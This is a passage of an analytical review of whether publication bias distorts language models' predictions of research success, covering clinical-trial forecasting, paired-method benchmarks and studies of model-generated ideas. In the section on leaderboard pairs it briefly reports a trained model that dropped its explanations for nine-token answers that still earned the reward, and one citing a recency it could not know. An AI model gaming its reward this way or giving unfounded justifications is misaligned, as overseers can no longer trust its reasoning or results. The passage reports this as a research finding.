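The null result gap measures how many published claims are false, not how many null results are missing, because both terms in the formula refer only to published hypotheses. In the invented example, the gap is 0.82 − 0.33 = 0.49. If the tests had made no mistakes, researchers would have published 80 of the 100 successes and 45 of the 900 failures. The literature would correctly report 64% of its methods as successful, so the gap would be zero. But 855 failures would remain unpublished, and a reader who took 64% as the base rate would overestimate the true rate of 10% by a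 factor of six.

### The amplification index

Chauhan then asks how much an AI scientist system might add to the distortion and assigns a multiplier to each stage: 1.4 for retrieving papers, 1.3 for generating text and 1.2 for evaluating it. Their product, about 2.18, is the "amplification index".

The multipliers are assumptions. Chauhan calls them first-order estimates and bases them loosely on other research. The generation figure, for instance, draws on a study in which language models overgeneralised the findings of scientific papers in 26% to 73% of their summaries. The retrieval figure is based partly on the difference in publication rates that Franco and colleagues found between strong and null results. That difference affects which studies get published, so it can't show which published papers a search program will retrieve. Chauhan's other evidence, that abstracts tend to leave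 out negative findings, is more relevant.

The paper also defines the index in two ways, first as the product of the multipliers alone, 2.18, and then as that product times the psychology gap of 0.56, which gives 1.22. A difference between two probabilities cannot exceed 1, so 1.22 cannot be a gap of the same kind. Chauhan describes this value as a "saturated regime" in which the system has little remaining pressure to represent failures, but does not explain what a given value of the index would predict about a system's output.

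Chauhan points out that smaller multipliers of 1.2, 1.15 and 1.1 still give an index of 1.52. But the definition requires every multiplier to be at least 1, so no choice of values could show a system reducing the bias. A program that deliberately searched for failed replications would need a multiplier below 1. The index describes the worry but adds no evidence for it. Chauhan does suggest a better approach, giving systems collections of papers with a known share of null results and measuring what the systems do with them.

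### Lee's two experiments

Lee proposes to test his claims on clinical trials, because public registries record many trials before anyone knows the results. In the first experiment, researchers would select 200 to 500 completed trials and give several language models only the information available at the start: the hypothesis, drug, disease, phase and design. Each model would estimate each trial's probability of success. Lee expects the models to systematically overestimate this probability for trials that failed.

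The second experiment would compare five conditions. Models would receive no extra information (A), related successful trials (B), related failed trials (C), both (D), or both with an analysis of why the failures occurred (E). The analysis would classify each failure as a flawed method, a sound experiment that found no effect, or unclear. Lee predicts that B will do worse than A because the successes will reinforce the models' optimism. He also predicts that D will beat C and E will beat D. He would also vary the number of failure records from 10 to 200.

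Lee ran neither experiment, and both designs need some changes. If 80% of the selected trials succeeded, a sensible forecaster with no other information would give every trial an 80% chance, including the ones that failed, so high probabilities for failed trials would not prove over-optimism. Researchers would need to compare the average prediction with the actual success rate. They would also need trials that reported their results after the models' training data ended, because a model might otherwise have learned the results in training.

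A more awkward problem is that the second experiment's main measure, the AUC, could miss the optimism that Lee expects. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen success a higher probability than a randomly chosen failure. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The AUC depends only on ranking, so if the successful examples in condition B raised every prediction by the same amount, the score would not change.

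### The nearest tests on clinical trials

Nobody appears to have published either experiment as Lee designed it, but some studies come close. Jin, Chen and colleagues ran an experiment similar to Lee's first before Lee proposed it (*Can artificial intelligence predict clinical trial outcomes?*, 2024). They gave several language models descriptions of trials completed after the models' training cut-offs and asked for a one-word answer, "success" or "failure". GPT-3.5 correctly labelled 99.8% of the successes but only 0.8% of the failures. GPT-4o mini labelled every trial a success, and GPT-4 correctly labelled about 6% of the failures.

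About 79% of the trials in GPT-3.5's set had succeeded, so this result may not reflect the optimism Lee describes. (Most drug candidates still fail, because a drug must pass several trials.) Someone who knew only that rate would be right most often by always answering "success". The one-word answers therefore don't show whether a model overestimates the base rate or estimates it well but has little ability to rank trials by their chance of success. A specialised program called HINT recognised 47% of the failures but only 58% of the successes, so it was hardly better than chance overall. The language models are also long out of date, and the GPT-4 family was tested on at most 74 trials.

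*CT Open* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the second experiment. It tested newer models on trials whose results were not public before a fixed date. In one condition, which resembles Lee's condition D, each model also received about 15 similar completed trials with their results. In the later of two test sets, this raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy at predicting whether a trial would meet its goal from 57.9% to 62.7%, but lowered GPT-5's from 58.2% to 55.6%. (These figures average the accuracy on positive and negative outcomes.) Both models stayed at about 74% when predicting whether a drug would beat the comparison treatment.

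Wang and colleagues examined cases where the extra trials changed a right answer to a wrong one. The retrieved trials were mostly relevant, but the models did not account for small, important differences between them and the trial in question. Lee's proposal would have the same problem, since a record of a failed experiment helps only if the model can judge how similar the new experiment is to it. Wang and colleagues did not give models only successes or only failures, so their results cannot test Lee's prediction about condition B.

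Drug developers have a commercial reason to try this. According to Fierce Biotech's *With fine-tuned AI models, OpenAI, Babylon aim to predict clinical trial successes*, OpenAI and the start-up Babylon Biosciences trained a version of o3-mini on scientific literature and findings from 430 trials. Its AUC on unseen studies rose from 0.65 to 0.84. Babylon's chief executive, Sacha Schermerhorn, said that a model that starts from published results will be "overly sanguine", because every published molecule has "cured some rodent model". AUC measures how well the model ranks trials, so lowering every prediction by the same amount would not have raised it. But the companies did not report how much of the gain came from failures and how much from the additional training in general.

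### Predictions in social science and biology

Social scientists have compared models' predictions with the measured effects of experiments, with mixed findings on effect size. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) reports that language models tend to overestimate effects on people's behaviour, which has led some researchers to propose using the models only to rank interventions. In *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists*, Bowen (2022) analysed predictions by 640 professionals and found that they too consistently overestimated how well interventions work. They did no better than simple rules such as "behavioral interventions have no effect". A biased literature may have caused both errors, but the professionals' enthusiasm for their own field would also explain theirs.

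Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, found a correlation of 0.85 between GPT-4's predictions and the actual effects in 70 survey experiments. That correlation doesn't show whether the predictions were the right size, because doubling every prediction would leave it unchanged. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) is more informative about size, because it checked the ranges that models gave for 3,068 effects from 39 papers, all released after the models' training cut-offs. The ranges contained the true effect about as often as they should have. The models worked from research plans that economists had registered in advance, and their forecasts clearly beat a prediction of zero. This is evidence that a model can be trained on a literature with publication bias and still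 judge effects reasonably well.

The clearest evidence against a general bias towards success comes from biology. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) asked models how likely a hypothesis was to be true, for example that a certain drug lowers the activity of a certain gene in a line of cancer cells. The models saw up to 16 related experimental results but not the one that settled the question. Half of the hypotheses were true. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol gave probabilities that were too low on average, whereas Lee's argument predicts that they would be too high.

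However, the researchers chose the 50% rate. If most drugs don't affect most genes, as seems likely, the low probabilities may have been sensible guesses about ordinary experiments. They still hurt the models' scores in this test. Both models ranked the hypotheses fairly well, with AUCs of about 0.75, but the average squared error of their probabilities was no better than if they had answered 50% every time.

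Igoe and colleagues then tried to correct the probabilities. Telling the models that half of the hypotheses were true somewhat improved their calibration but worsened their ranking. A mathematical rescaling fitted to known outcomes greatly improved calibration and, by design, left the ranking unchanged. Training a smaller open model on thousands of hypotheses with known answers improved both, raising its AUC to 0.82. When the researchers trained it on two areas of biology and tested it on a third, its calibration carried over but its ability to rank did not. We would expect this from the example of the 1,000 methods, since a base rate is a single number, while ranking requires knowledge of particular ideas. However, the researchers note that the calibration may have carried over only because all three areas had the same 50% base rate.

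## Predicting which of two published methods did better

Doing well on a test about gene activity is weak evidence that a model can predict whether a new training method will beat an old one. In the largest machine learning tests, a model reads descriptions of two published methods and predicts which one scored higher. Papers contain thousands of such comparisons, so researchers can build a big test without running any experiments, but the test can't include ideas that nobody published.

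### Pairs from the same paper

Jiaxin Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) built the first benchmark for this task in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. (They are a different group from the Wen and colleagues who retested the optimizers.) Each question uses two methods that a single paper compared on the same benchmarks, such as two ways of jailbreaking a chatbot (getting it to break its safety rules). A model reads a summary of each method, with the results left out, and picks the one it predicts will do better. The correct answer is the method that won on most of the benchmarks.

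Both methods come from one paper, so the same people usually ran them on the same data, and a difference in score is less likely to be due to one team having more computing power. People then checked the test pairs by hand. The most common mistake they found was treating a measure such as perplexity, where lower is better, as if higher were better. They also removed pairs in which one "idea" was only a reference point, set up unfairly to mark the best or worst possible score.

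Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested on papers published after GPT-4.1's training text ended, to keep the model from remembering the answers. They used 6,000 pairs of ideas with known winners for training and 1,585 for testing. GPT-4.1 was their base model, and they fine-tuned it on the training pairs, which means they trained the finished model further on examples of this particular task. Their system also includes a retrieval agent, a program that searches for related papers and gives the model what it finds.

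The system picked the winner in 77% of the test pairs, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. Models without the fine-tuning scored near 50%, including OpenAI's o3, even when it had the same retrieved papers.

The researchers also compared the system with 25 human experts on 45 pairs from natural language processing. The system got 29 pairs right (64.4%) and the experts 22 (48.9%), a difference of seven pairs that the abstract calls a large margin. The 95% intervals are about 50% to 77% for the system and 35% to 63% for the experts, so the true difference could be small. The experts clearly found the task hard. The system also did worse on these pairs than on the whole test, so they may have been harder than most.

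### What a score of 50% means

Language models often favour an option because of its position, for example by picking whichever method they read first. To guard against this, the researchers asked about each pair in both orders and gave credit only if the model chose the winner both times. This rule changes what a guesser would score:

| Way of answering | Score under the two-order rule | Share of single answers that are right |
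|---|---|---|
| Always pick the first method listed | 0% | 50% |
| Flip a coin for every answer | 25% | 50% |
| Always pick the longer summary, if length is unrelated to winning | 50% | 50% |
| Know the winner in half of the pairs and pick the first method listed in the rest | 50% | 75% |

The last two models get the same score, though only the second model's choices reflect any knowledge of research, and they reflect a good deal. When a model switches its choice because the order changed, exactly one of its two answers is right. Its ordinary accuracy is therefore its two-order score plus half the share of pairs on which it switched. A two-order score of 50% can correspond to an ordinary accuracy from 50% to 75%.

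So o3 did no better than random guessing only if the guesser picks a method at random and keeps that choice when the order is reversed. Independent coin flips would have scored 25%. Some of the improvement from fine-tuning may also come from greater consistency, which a laboratory could get more cheaply by asking a model without fine-tuning in both orders and averaging its probabilities. Consistency probably doesn't explain the whole improvement, because a model that scores 50% can have an ordinary accuracy of at most 75%, and the fine-tuned system's was at least 77%.

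If the experts read each pair only once, the rule also held the system to a stricter standard. The experts could have scored 50% by guessing, while the system had to be right twice on each pair, so the two percentages would somewhat understate how well the system did by comparison.

### Abstracts made the predictions worse

Chauhan argued that AI scientist systems pick up a bias when they search the literature, because abstracts emphasise good news. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested how retrieval affects predictions of which of two published methods did better. Accuracy was 42.0% without any retrieved papers. It fell to 38.8% when the model received only abstracts, and the model favoured older ideas. Accuracy rose to 53.0% when the agent used whole papers.

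A likely reason is that abstracts praising an older method have accumulated for years, while a new method has none. The older method's weaknesses are more likely to appear in the results tables and ablations of later papers than in their abstracts. This explanation fits McGreivy and Hakim's sample of abstracts, nearly all of which reported only good results.

The rise of eleven points is more convincing than the drop of about three, which is small. Lee and Chauhan worry that a skewed literature makes models overrate new ideas, but here the abstracts biased the model towards old ones. The older method has more published successes, which can make any method look good.

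### How selection enters the test

Many of the pairs compare a paper's new method with one of its baselines, and the new method usually wins, because a method that loses to its baselines rarely leads to a paper. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues also excluded papers about "rethinking" a topic. Such papers often show that a simple or older method does as well as its supposed successors, so excluding them removed a good source of pairs in which the newer idea lost.

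If the new method wins in 85 of a test's 100 pairs, someone who always chooses the new method will score 85%. If the same person judged a laboratory's untried ideas, of which 20% would beat the baseline, always choosing the new idea would be right only 20% of the time. The optimism that Lee predicts would therefore help a model on published pairs, so a high score cannot show that the model is free of it.

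The answers also repeat any errors in the papers. A pair drawn from the Sophia paper would list Sophia as the winner over AdamW, though the retest found no significant advantage on smaller models. A model that correctly predicted the retest's result would be marked wrong. To score well, a model has to predict the published result, which is usually but not always what a careful comparison would find.

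Asking a model to choose between two methods also tests only whether it can rank them, not whether it knows how often methods succeed or how large the gains are. To detect optimism about ideas in general, researchers have to ask about ideas one at a time and include poor ones. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) did something close to this with SoundnessBench, a set of 1,099 machine learning proposals reconstructed from papers submitted to the International Conference on Learning Representations. They found a widespread bias towards optimism across 12 language models, which often rated weak proposals as sound. However, they judged the proposals by reviewers' soundness scores, which don't always reflect whether the method worked.

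### Tests for shortcuts

A system could also do well by following a crude rule, such as choosing the newer, longer or more complicated idea. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues checked for this by dividing the test pairs according to whether a suspected rule gave the right answer. A system that used only that rule would score 100% on the pairs where the rule was right and 0% on the rest.

The researchers wrote some of these tests and had a language model suggest more. Given five pairs at a time, the model described how the ideas the system preferred differed from the others. After 500 rounds, the researchers discarded any suggested test that gave the right answer for fewer than 25% or more than 75% of the pairs, which left 289. On average, the system scored 81.3% on pairs where a suggested test gave the right answer and 68.5% on pairs where it did not.

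For 34 of the 289 rules, the system's accuracy fell below 62% on the pairs where the rule failed. These included preferring the more complex idea and preferring one made for a specific task or domain. Accuracy did not fall below 62% for the rules of preferring new architectures, mathematical complexity or complete novelty. The researchers also report that the system is robust to recency bias, the habit of favouring newer ideas, which they think people are prone to.

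These results show that the system does not merely follow one of the rules tested. It may still rely slightly on many of them, which would be consistent with the average difference of 13 points. A more direct check on selection would divide the pairs by whether the winner was the paper's own method. Authors write pages about their own idea and perhaps a paragraph about a baseline, so the two summaries may read differently even without dates or results. The recency test covers part of this, because the baseline is usually the older method.

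### Thirty-three unpublished ideas

Jiaxin Wen and colleagues also tested the system on ideas that had never appeared on the internet. They started with 35 ideas for prompting methods, which are ways of wording and organising instructions to a language model. Half came from a language model and half from human experts, and expert researchers had spent an average of 103 hours implementing each one. Wen and colleagues paired each idea with its baseline and dropped the ties, which left 33 pairs.

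The system was right on 21 of the 33 pairs, or 63.6%, with a 95% interval of roughly 47% to 78%. That interval includes the 50% expected from a consistent guesser and, only just, the 77% on published pairs. A consistent guesser would get 21 or more right about 8% of the time. We would expect a lower score if selection had made the published pairs easier, but 33 pairs are too few to establish that there was any drop.

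How to interpret the system's 63.6% also depends on how many of the 33 ideas beat their baselines. If 22 had lost, somebody who always chose the baseline would have scored 67%, slightly more than the system. If about half had won, 63.6% would be a modest but real sign of judgment. To get a margin of error of five points, the researchers would need around 350 pairs. At 103 hours per idea, that is about 36,000 hours, or 18 years for one person working full time. Using published pairs is tempting because other researchers have already done this work.

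### Pairs from leaderboards

In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) built a larger collection of 11,488 pairs from Papers with Code, a website that ranked published methods on each benchmark until it shut down. Almost all the pairs are from natural language processing, and the researchers kept 869 pairs for testing. Each question compares two methods on a single benchmark, usually from different papers. As in the earlier study, the summaries leave out the results. The researchers checked the test summaries against the papers and fixed or removed the ones that were incomplete (about 4%) or incorrect (about 8%).

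They mainly trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, small by current standards. In the table, the "direct" version learned only to name the winner. Through reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards a model for correct answers, the "reasoning" version learned to write an explanation before naming the winner. All the scores use the two-order rule.

| Model | Main test (869 pairs) | Other fields, 2024 or later (705 pairs) | Jiaxin Wen's test set |
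|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 20.1% | 3.6% | 2.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, direct | 77.1% | 45.7% | 63.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning | 71.4% | 49.1% | 67.5% |
| GPT-5, untrained, high reasoning setting | 61.1% | 46.0% | not tested |

The untrained scores show how much the order of the two methods matters. A model can hardly score 2.7% unless it changes its answer on nearly every pair when the order is swapped, so its accuracy with each pair shown in only one order was probably close to 50%. Mule and colleagues correctly put random guessing at 25%, but in an appendix they describe untrained scores of 20% to 30% as well below chance, which is true only in comparison with a guesser who picks the same method in both orders.

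Part of the jump from 20% to 77% therefore came from learning to ignore the order. The researchers trained their models on every pair in both orders, and the models then gave the same answer in both orders for more than 85% of the pairs. By the earlier formula, the direct model's ordinary accuracy was between 77% and 85%. GPT-5's could have been from 61% to 81%, depending on how often its answer changed when the order was reversed. The small model may be better than GPT-5 at predicting which method wins, but the published scores exaggerate the difference if GPT-5's answers changed often.

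The main test also gives the trained models some help. Mule and colleagues divided the ideas from each period between training and testing instead of splitting them by date, so a model could learn which kinds of method did well on a leaderboard in a given year and apply this to other methods from the same year. They also used only pairs whose scores were about one, two or three standard deviations apart, which excludes near-ties. The direct model scored 71% on the closest pairs and about 85% on the others. A laboratory choosing between its two best ideas would often face a smaller difference than in any of these pairs.

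Knowing which idea is newer also helps. The newer idea won in 482 of the 869 test pairs and the older one in 185, while in the other 202 both ideas came from the same year. Somebody who always chose the newer idea, and guessed consistently when the years matched, would score about 67%, which is higher than GPT-5's score. The summaries contain no dates, but a reader can often recognise an older method by the techniques it uses.

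The direct model seems to rely partly on which idea is newer. It scored 84.9% when the newer idea had won, 69.7% when the older one had, and 65.4% when the years matched. The reasoning version sometimes justified its choice by calling one idea "more recent", though it had no information about dates. Another version, trained without examples of good explanations, stopped explaining its choices and gave nine-token answers that still earned the reward.

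### How far the training carried over

Mule and colleagues ran two tests that deal with some of these problems. One used 705 pairs from other fields, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules, with results from 2024 or later. The best trained model scored 49.1% and GPT-5 46.0%, so most of the advantage from training disappeared. This test is also harder by design, because the researchers did not exclude near-ties, and GPT-5 fell by 15 points even though it had not been trained for the task. The other test used the 52 pairs whose papers all dated from 2025 or later. The best trained model was right on 30 and GPT-5 on 25, a difference too small to interpret.

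For the other test, they obtained Jiaxin Wen and colleagues' test set, which they count as 1,750 pairs instead of 1,585. Their reasoning model scored 67.5%, compared with 51.4% for GPT-4.1 with retrieval but no fine-tuning. This test gives the better evidence that training on some published comparisons helps with others, because a different group built it in a different way. But the date split offers less protection here, because Wen and colleagues chose it to suit GPT-4.1, and the developers of Qwen3 have not published a cut-off date.

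A method that loses on a leaderboard has often won in its own paper, so the rule that the authors' own method wins is less useful here than for pairs taken from a single paper. But each team may have used a different language model or a different amount of computing, so the winner's idea may not be the reason it won. A leaderboard of published results also omits any method that its inventor dropped after a week, so neither collection can show how a model would have judged such ideas.

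Researchers can avoid this gap by evaluating models on ideas that someone tests regardless of how promising they look, and newer models do fairly well on such evaluations without being trained for the task. In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) had a language model choose which candidate solutions a research agent should run. A research agent is a language model that proposes, codes and runs experiments with little human help. The agent's average score on a set of research tasks rose from 0.684 to 0.711, and to 0.729 when the model making the choices could also run small pilot experiments. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (October 2026) reported that five models without task-specific training predicted correctly in 69% to 82% of cases whether a change to machine learning code would raise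 or lower the score.

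## Research ideas from models, before and after they are run

These tests all start from existing ideas. Language models can also write thousands of their own research proposals, and experts often like them. But someone has to carry out the proposals, including those that turn out to fail, to find out whether they are any good.

### Forty-three projects

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) did this in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, using ideas for new prompting methods from an earlier experiment by the same Stanford group. Experts had written some of the ideas, and an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, had written the rest. Expert reviewers had scored them all without knowing the source of each idea.

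Forty-three researchers then each carried out one idea. Of these ideas, 19 came from people and 24 from the model. Each researcher named some preferred topics, such as reducing social bias or improving mathematical reasoning, and received a random idea on one of them without learning its source. The researchers could change details of the experiments but not the method itself. They spent an average of 103 hours on the work, and each wrote it up as a four-page paper. Fifty-eight reviewers, who also didn't know the source of the ideas, scored the results from 1 to 10.

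| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Model ideas, before | Model ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Before anyone ran the experiments, the model's ideas scored clearly higher than the human ideas on all four measures. Afterwards they scored lower on all four, but with only 43 projects these differences could be due to chance. Three of them become significant if each of the 181 reviews counts as a separate observation, but four or five reviews of the same project are hardly independent. There is firmer evidence that the model's ideas fell further. Their overall score dropped by 2.0 points, compared with 0.6 for the human ideas, and the difference between the drops was significant on every measure.

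The effectiveness scores are the most useful here because they let us compare a prediction with a result. On the second review form, 3 means that a method is about as good as the baselines, 5 means mixed results, and 6 means it is noticeably better on some tests. The first reviewers gave the model's ideas an average of 6.0, but the finished projects averaged 4.1. For the human ideas, the prediction and the result were both 4.8. So on average the experts were about right about the human ideas but much too optimistic about the model's.

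They were also poor at predicting which ideas would work. The correlation between predicted and measured effectiveness was 0.02 for the human ideas and 0.17 for the model's. With so few projects, the true correlation could still be moderate, but by comparison, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues' system may have done quite well in scoring 63.6% on unpublished pairs.

Reviewers in this experiment thought Claude's ideas were better than they turned out to be. Si and colleagues did not ask Claude how likely its ideas were to succeed, so the experiment does not show whether Claude would have overestimated them too.

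### Other reasons for the fall

Part of the fall came from changes the researchers made to the experiments. Six of the model's 24 ideas called for people, such as native speakers of several languages, to judge the outputs. The researchers used automatic scoring instead to save time and money, and a reviewer later criticised one of the projects for this. Another idea relied on a dataset that does not exist. But when Si and colleagues left out the six ideas that had called for human judges, the model's ideas still fell significantly further.

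The reviewers also looked at different things the second time. Before the experiments, they had to guess whether a method would work, and many gave it the benefit of the doubt. One wrote of a model idea, "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough, it would be a solid paper". Afterwards, nearly all of them discussed the results, and they noticed missing baselines and high running costs that hardly anyone had mentioned before. This happened with both kinds of idea, so it explains the larger fall for the model's ideas only if they had gained more from the benefit of the doubt. They may have gained more if the proposals promised bigger studies or made their methods sound more convincing.

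Effort is another possible cause. The researchers spent an average of 94 hours on each model idea and 113 on each human one. Groups this small can easily differ by that much by chance, and reviewers gave both groups nearly the same marks for following the original idea and for code quality. Poor results could also have led to the shorter hours, because a researcher whose method is plainly failing has less reason to keep working on it.

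All the ideas concerned prompting, where a project requires few resources and a plausible new method is easy to describe. The gap could be larger or smaller for ideas that involve training a model.

### Newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with human researchers and newer models, probably partly because of the cost. At the rates Si and colleagues paid, the researchers and reviewers would have earned about $120,000 in total, before any computing costs. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) does include 30 ideas from 28 people who work on AI safety, but it does not treat them as a direct comparison because those people had no chance to revise their ideas.

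The Stanford group has since replaced the human researchers with a program. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) had Claude 4.5 Opus, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 propose hundreds of ideas for two tasks, and the program ran them. One task was to improve a standard recipe for teaching a small language model mathematics. The standard recipe reached 48.0% accuracy and the best idea reached 69.4%, slightly above the best entry by a student on a Stanford course (68.8%). The other task was to train a small language model faster. The best idea cut the training time from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, though human competitors had got it down to 2.1.

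For every model and on both tasks, ideas that changed the algorithm scored below the baseline on average, even though the models could see the results of earlier attempts. A few very bad runs can pull down an average, so this does not show what share of the ideas helped. Readers' impression of the results depends heavily on which ideas get reported, because a paper that described only the best idea would have shown a 21-point gain and left out the rest.

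*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) tested six models from the autumn of 2026, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Each model read seven recent papers on language processing and proposed five small experiments per paper, once working alone and once as a team. For each experiment, the model set a threshold, such as a difference of five percentage points, and estimated the probability that the result would pass it. The model also ranked the five experiments by how much each deserved to be pursued. Other programs then attempted all 415 experiments, including those ranked last, so failed experiments were not left out of the record.

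About 37% of the results passed their thresholds. The models' forecasts were somewhat informative, with an average squared error of 0.192, compared with 0.240 for a forecaster who always predicted the pass rate seen on the other papers. When the models ranked the experiments, their first choice was the one the judges valued most in 38% of cases, compared with 20% for a random pick, but the experiment that the model had written down first did about as well.

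Pass rates are an imperfect measure of the quality of a model's ideas. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol set stricter tests than the two larger Claude models and passed them about half as often, but they proposed two thirds of the experiments that the judges considered neither obvious nor merely a check of the paper. Kanke had no human ideas for comparison, and the judges were language models, two of which had also proposed experiments.

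### Hypotheses of no effect

A researcher can also propose that something makes no difference, for example that a drug does not affect survival. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, looked for such null hypotheses among ideas from 26 language models. They collected 121,640 recent preprints (papers posted online before peer review) and had a model extract each one's puzzle, some background and the scientists' hypotheses. The 26 models then proposed hypotheses after seeing only the puzzle and background.

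Biology supplied 68% of the preprints, and the rest came from medicine, chemistry and social science. Bao and colleagues excluded the main preprint server for machine learning, partly because language models' training data contains so many of its papers and partly because most of those papers do not test hypotheses in the classical sense. The findings therefore apply to machine learning only by analogy.

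Of the 6,749 scientists who took part, 5,259 supplied 25,139 usable sets of ratings. Each scientist rated up to five model-generated ideas derived from their own preprint for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true, and whether they would want to adopt the idea. They cared most about whether an idea was likely to be true, and preferred ideas that resembled their own. Nobody ran the experiments, so these are ratings of untested ideas, like the Stanford reviewers' ratings that proved misleading.

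A program counted null hypotheses by searching the text for claims of no effect, no difference or no relationship. According to the paper's abstract, no model spontaneously proposes them, but the results support a slightly weaker claim. Scientists proposed null hypotheses infrequently, and all 26 models, including two that could search the web, did so even less often. The models, which include GPT-4o and o3, date from 2025 or earlier, and nobody seems to have repeated the count with newer ones.

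Bao and colleagues blame the file drawer, which leaves models with few examples of such claims, but the design of the task is another possible explanation. In the paper's example, the puzzle is why borrowers who are jointly responsible for a loan repay more reliably than individual borrowers. "There is no difference" would be a strange answer. A null hypothesis fits more naturally with a question such as "does A increase B?", but the researchers discarded puzzles that came too close to the scientists' own hypotheses, and they give that question as an example of one that is too close. The scientists' hypotheses came from the finished papers and were not written as answers to the extracted puzzles.

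### Null claims after ChatGPT

If scientists now get many of their hypotheses and much of their wording from such models, null claims could become rarer in the literature too. Bao and colleagues ran their program on the abstracts of 38.9 million papers in medicine and social science, published between 2010 and 2025. On average, 74% of the medical abstracts and 77% of the social science abstracts contained no null claim. This share had been falling for years, perhaps because of reforms such as registering studies in advance. It rose sharply in both fields after ChatGPT was released in November 2022, and rose more in medicine, where researchers use AI more.

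The timing is weak evidence of a cause. The comparison involves only two fields, which differ in many ways besides their use of AI. The program that measured AI use looked for papers with AI as a method or subject, so it could not identify papers written with a chatbot's help. The analysis also includes only abstracts. A chatbot asked to shorten an abstract may cut the sentence reporting that one treatment made no difference, even though the result stays in the paper. That omission would still matter for research agents that read mainly abstracts, and abstracts already made Jiaxin Wen and colleagues' predictions slightly worse.

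### Next year's papers as a yardstick

Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, compared models' proposals with what researchers went on to publish, instead of using expert ratings or experiments. They took four areas of computer science, including code generation and automated research, and gave six models access to the literature up to the end of 2025. The models wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the team compared with about 11,600 papers from the first eight months of 2026.

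One score measures whether proposals cite the same earlier work as the new papers. For any two documents, it divides the number of sources they share by the total number of distinct sources across both lists. Two papers that each cite 30 sources and share 10 would score 10/50, or 20%. The researchers matched each proposal with its closest paper and each paper with its closest proposal, then combined the two averages.

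The other score concerns ideas. A language model summarised each document under five headings, such as problem, motivation and approach, and another checked whether the summaries agreed. Rarer matches count for more. In machine learning systems, 43% of the new papers shared their motivation with a similar new paper, but only 4% shared their approach. Each match is weighted by −log₂ of the corresponding share, so a match on approach counts almost four times as much as one on motivation.

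Zhong and colleagues scored the 2026 papers against one another to set a human level. The models reached about 26% of this level on citations and 18% on ideas. The human level for ideas was only 11% to 14%, so the models' average score on ideas was about 2%, not 18%.

The models' ideas were much closer to the human papers in the problems they addressed than in how they solved them. One of the 2026 papers deals with large models that waste time fetching specialised parts, known as experts, from slower memory. Its method trains the model to reuse recently fetched experts. A proposal by the model Qwen3.8-27B had the same problem and motivation but a different approach, which was to predict which experts would be needed and fetch them early. *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Agents' ideas agreed with human papers on 24%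 of the items about the research problem, but on only 5% in each of the other categories, such as method.

### What published papers cannot score

The yardstick includes only published papers. If three laboratories tried early fetching in 2026, found that it didn't help and didn't publish the result, the Qwen proposal would get the same mark for its approach as if the idea had made no sense. A low mark might be fair, since the idea failed, but it wouldn't show that the model thinks differently from researchers, since three groups had the same idea.

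The human level doesn't have this handicap, because it compares published papers with other published papers. Suppose researchers try 1,000 ideas in a year and publish 200 of them. If a model proposed exactly the same mix of ideas, four fifths of its proposals would never appear in print, and it would probably score below the human level despite having the same taste. A fairer human level would come from the plans researchers had at the end of 2025, including those they later dropped. The same problem affects *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (Tang and Yang, 2026), which found that agents' ideas covered 28.5% of the following year's leading keywords, compared with 36.5% for human papers that built on the same work.

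Zhong and colleagues have two pieces of evidence that this filter does not explain the whole gap. They increased the number of proposals up to 17-fold, which should have made up for many wasted ones, but the scores levelled off well below the human level. Eleven reviewers also assessed 96 proposals and 96 of the new papers without knowing which were which. Their expectation of success, on a scale from 0 to 100, averaged 71 for the papers and 50 for the proposals. Proposals that matched no paper averaged lowest, at 47, and the researchers conclude that these were weaker ideas rather than missed opportunities.

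That conclusion relies on the kind of judgment that barely correlated with results at Stanford. The reviewers also recognised 86% of the proposals as model-written (they wrongly suspected 39% of the papers), which may have influenced their scores. The papers also had an advantage, since their authors had usually made the method work before describing it. This may be why reviewers here rated the models' ideas below the human ones, while the Stanford reviewers, who compared untested ideas from both, at first preferred the model's.

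The scores also correspond poorly to the reviewers' ratings of the models. Llama 4 Scout, the oldest of the six, matched the most human ideas but got the lowest ratings. DeepSeek-V4-Flash got the highest ratings, close to those of the published papers, and matched among the fewest ideas. A high score is therefore not a reliable sign of good ideas, perhaps because vague proposals match more easily. The six models include several small, cheap ones and none of the strongest available in late 2026.

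### What missing failures would explain

Publication bias alone does not quite predict the shortage of null hypotheses, even though the shortage looks like the clearest effect of a skewed literature. The human hypotheses also came from papers, so a model that copied the mix in papers should propose null hypotheses about as often as the scientists did. All 26 models proposed fewer. One simple explanation is that models favour the most likely kind of answer, which would make null hypotheses even rarer in their output than in the skewed literature. If 5% of the hypotheses in papers were null, a model that always gave the most typical kind would never propose one.

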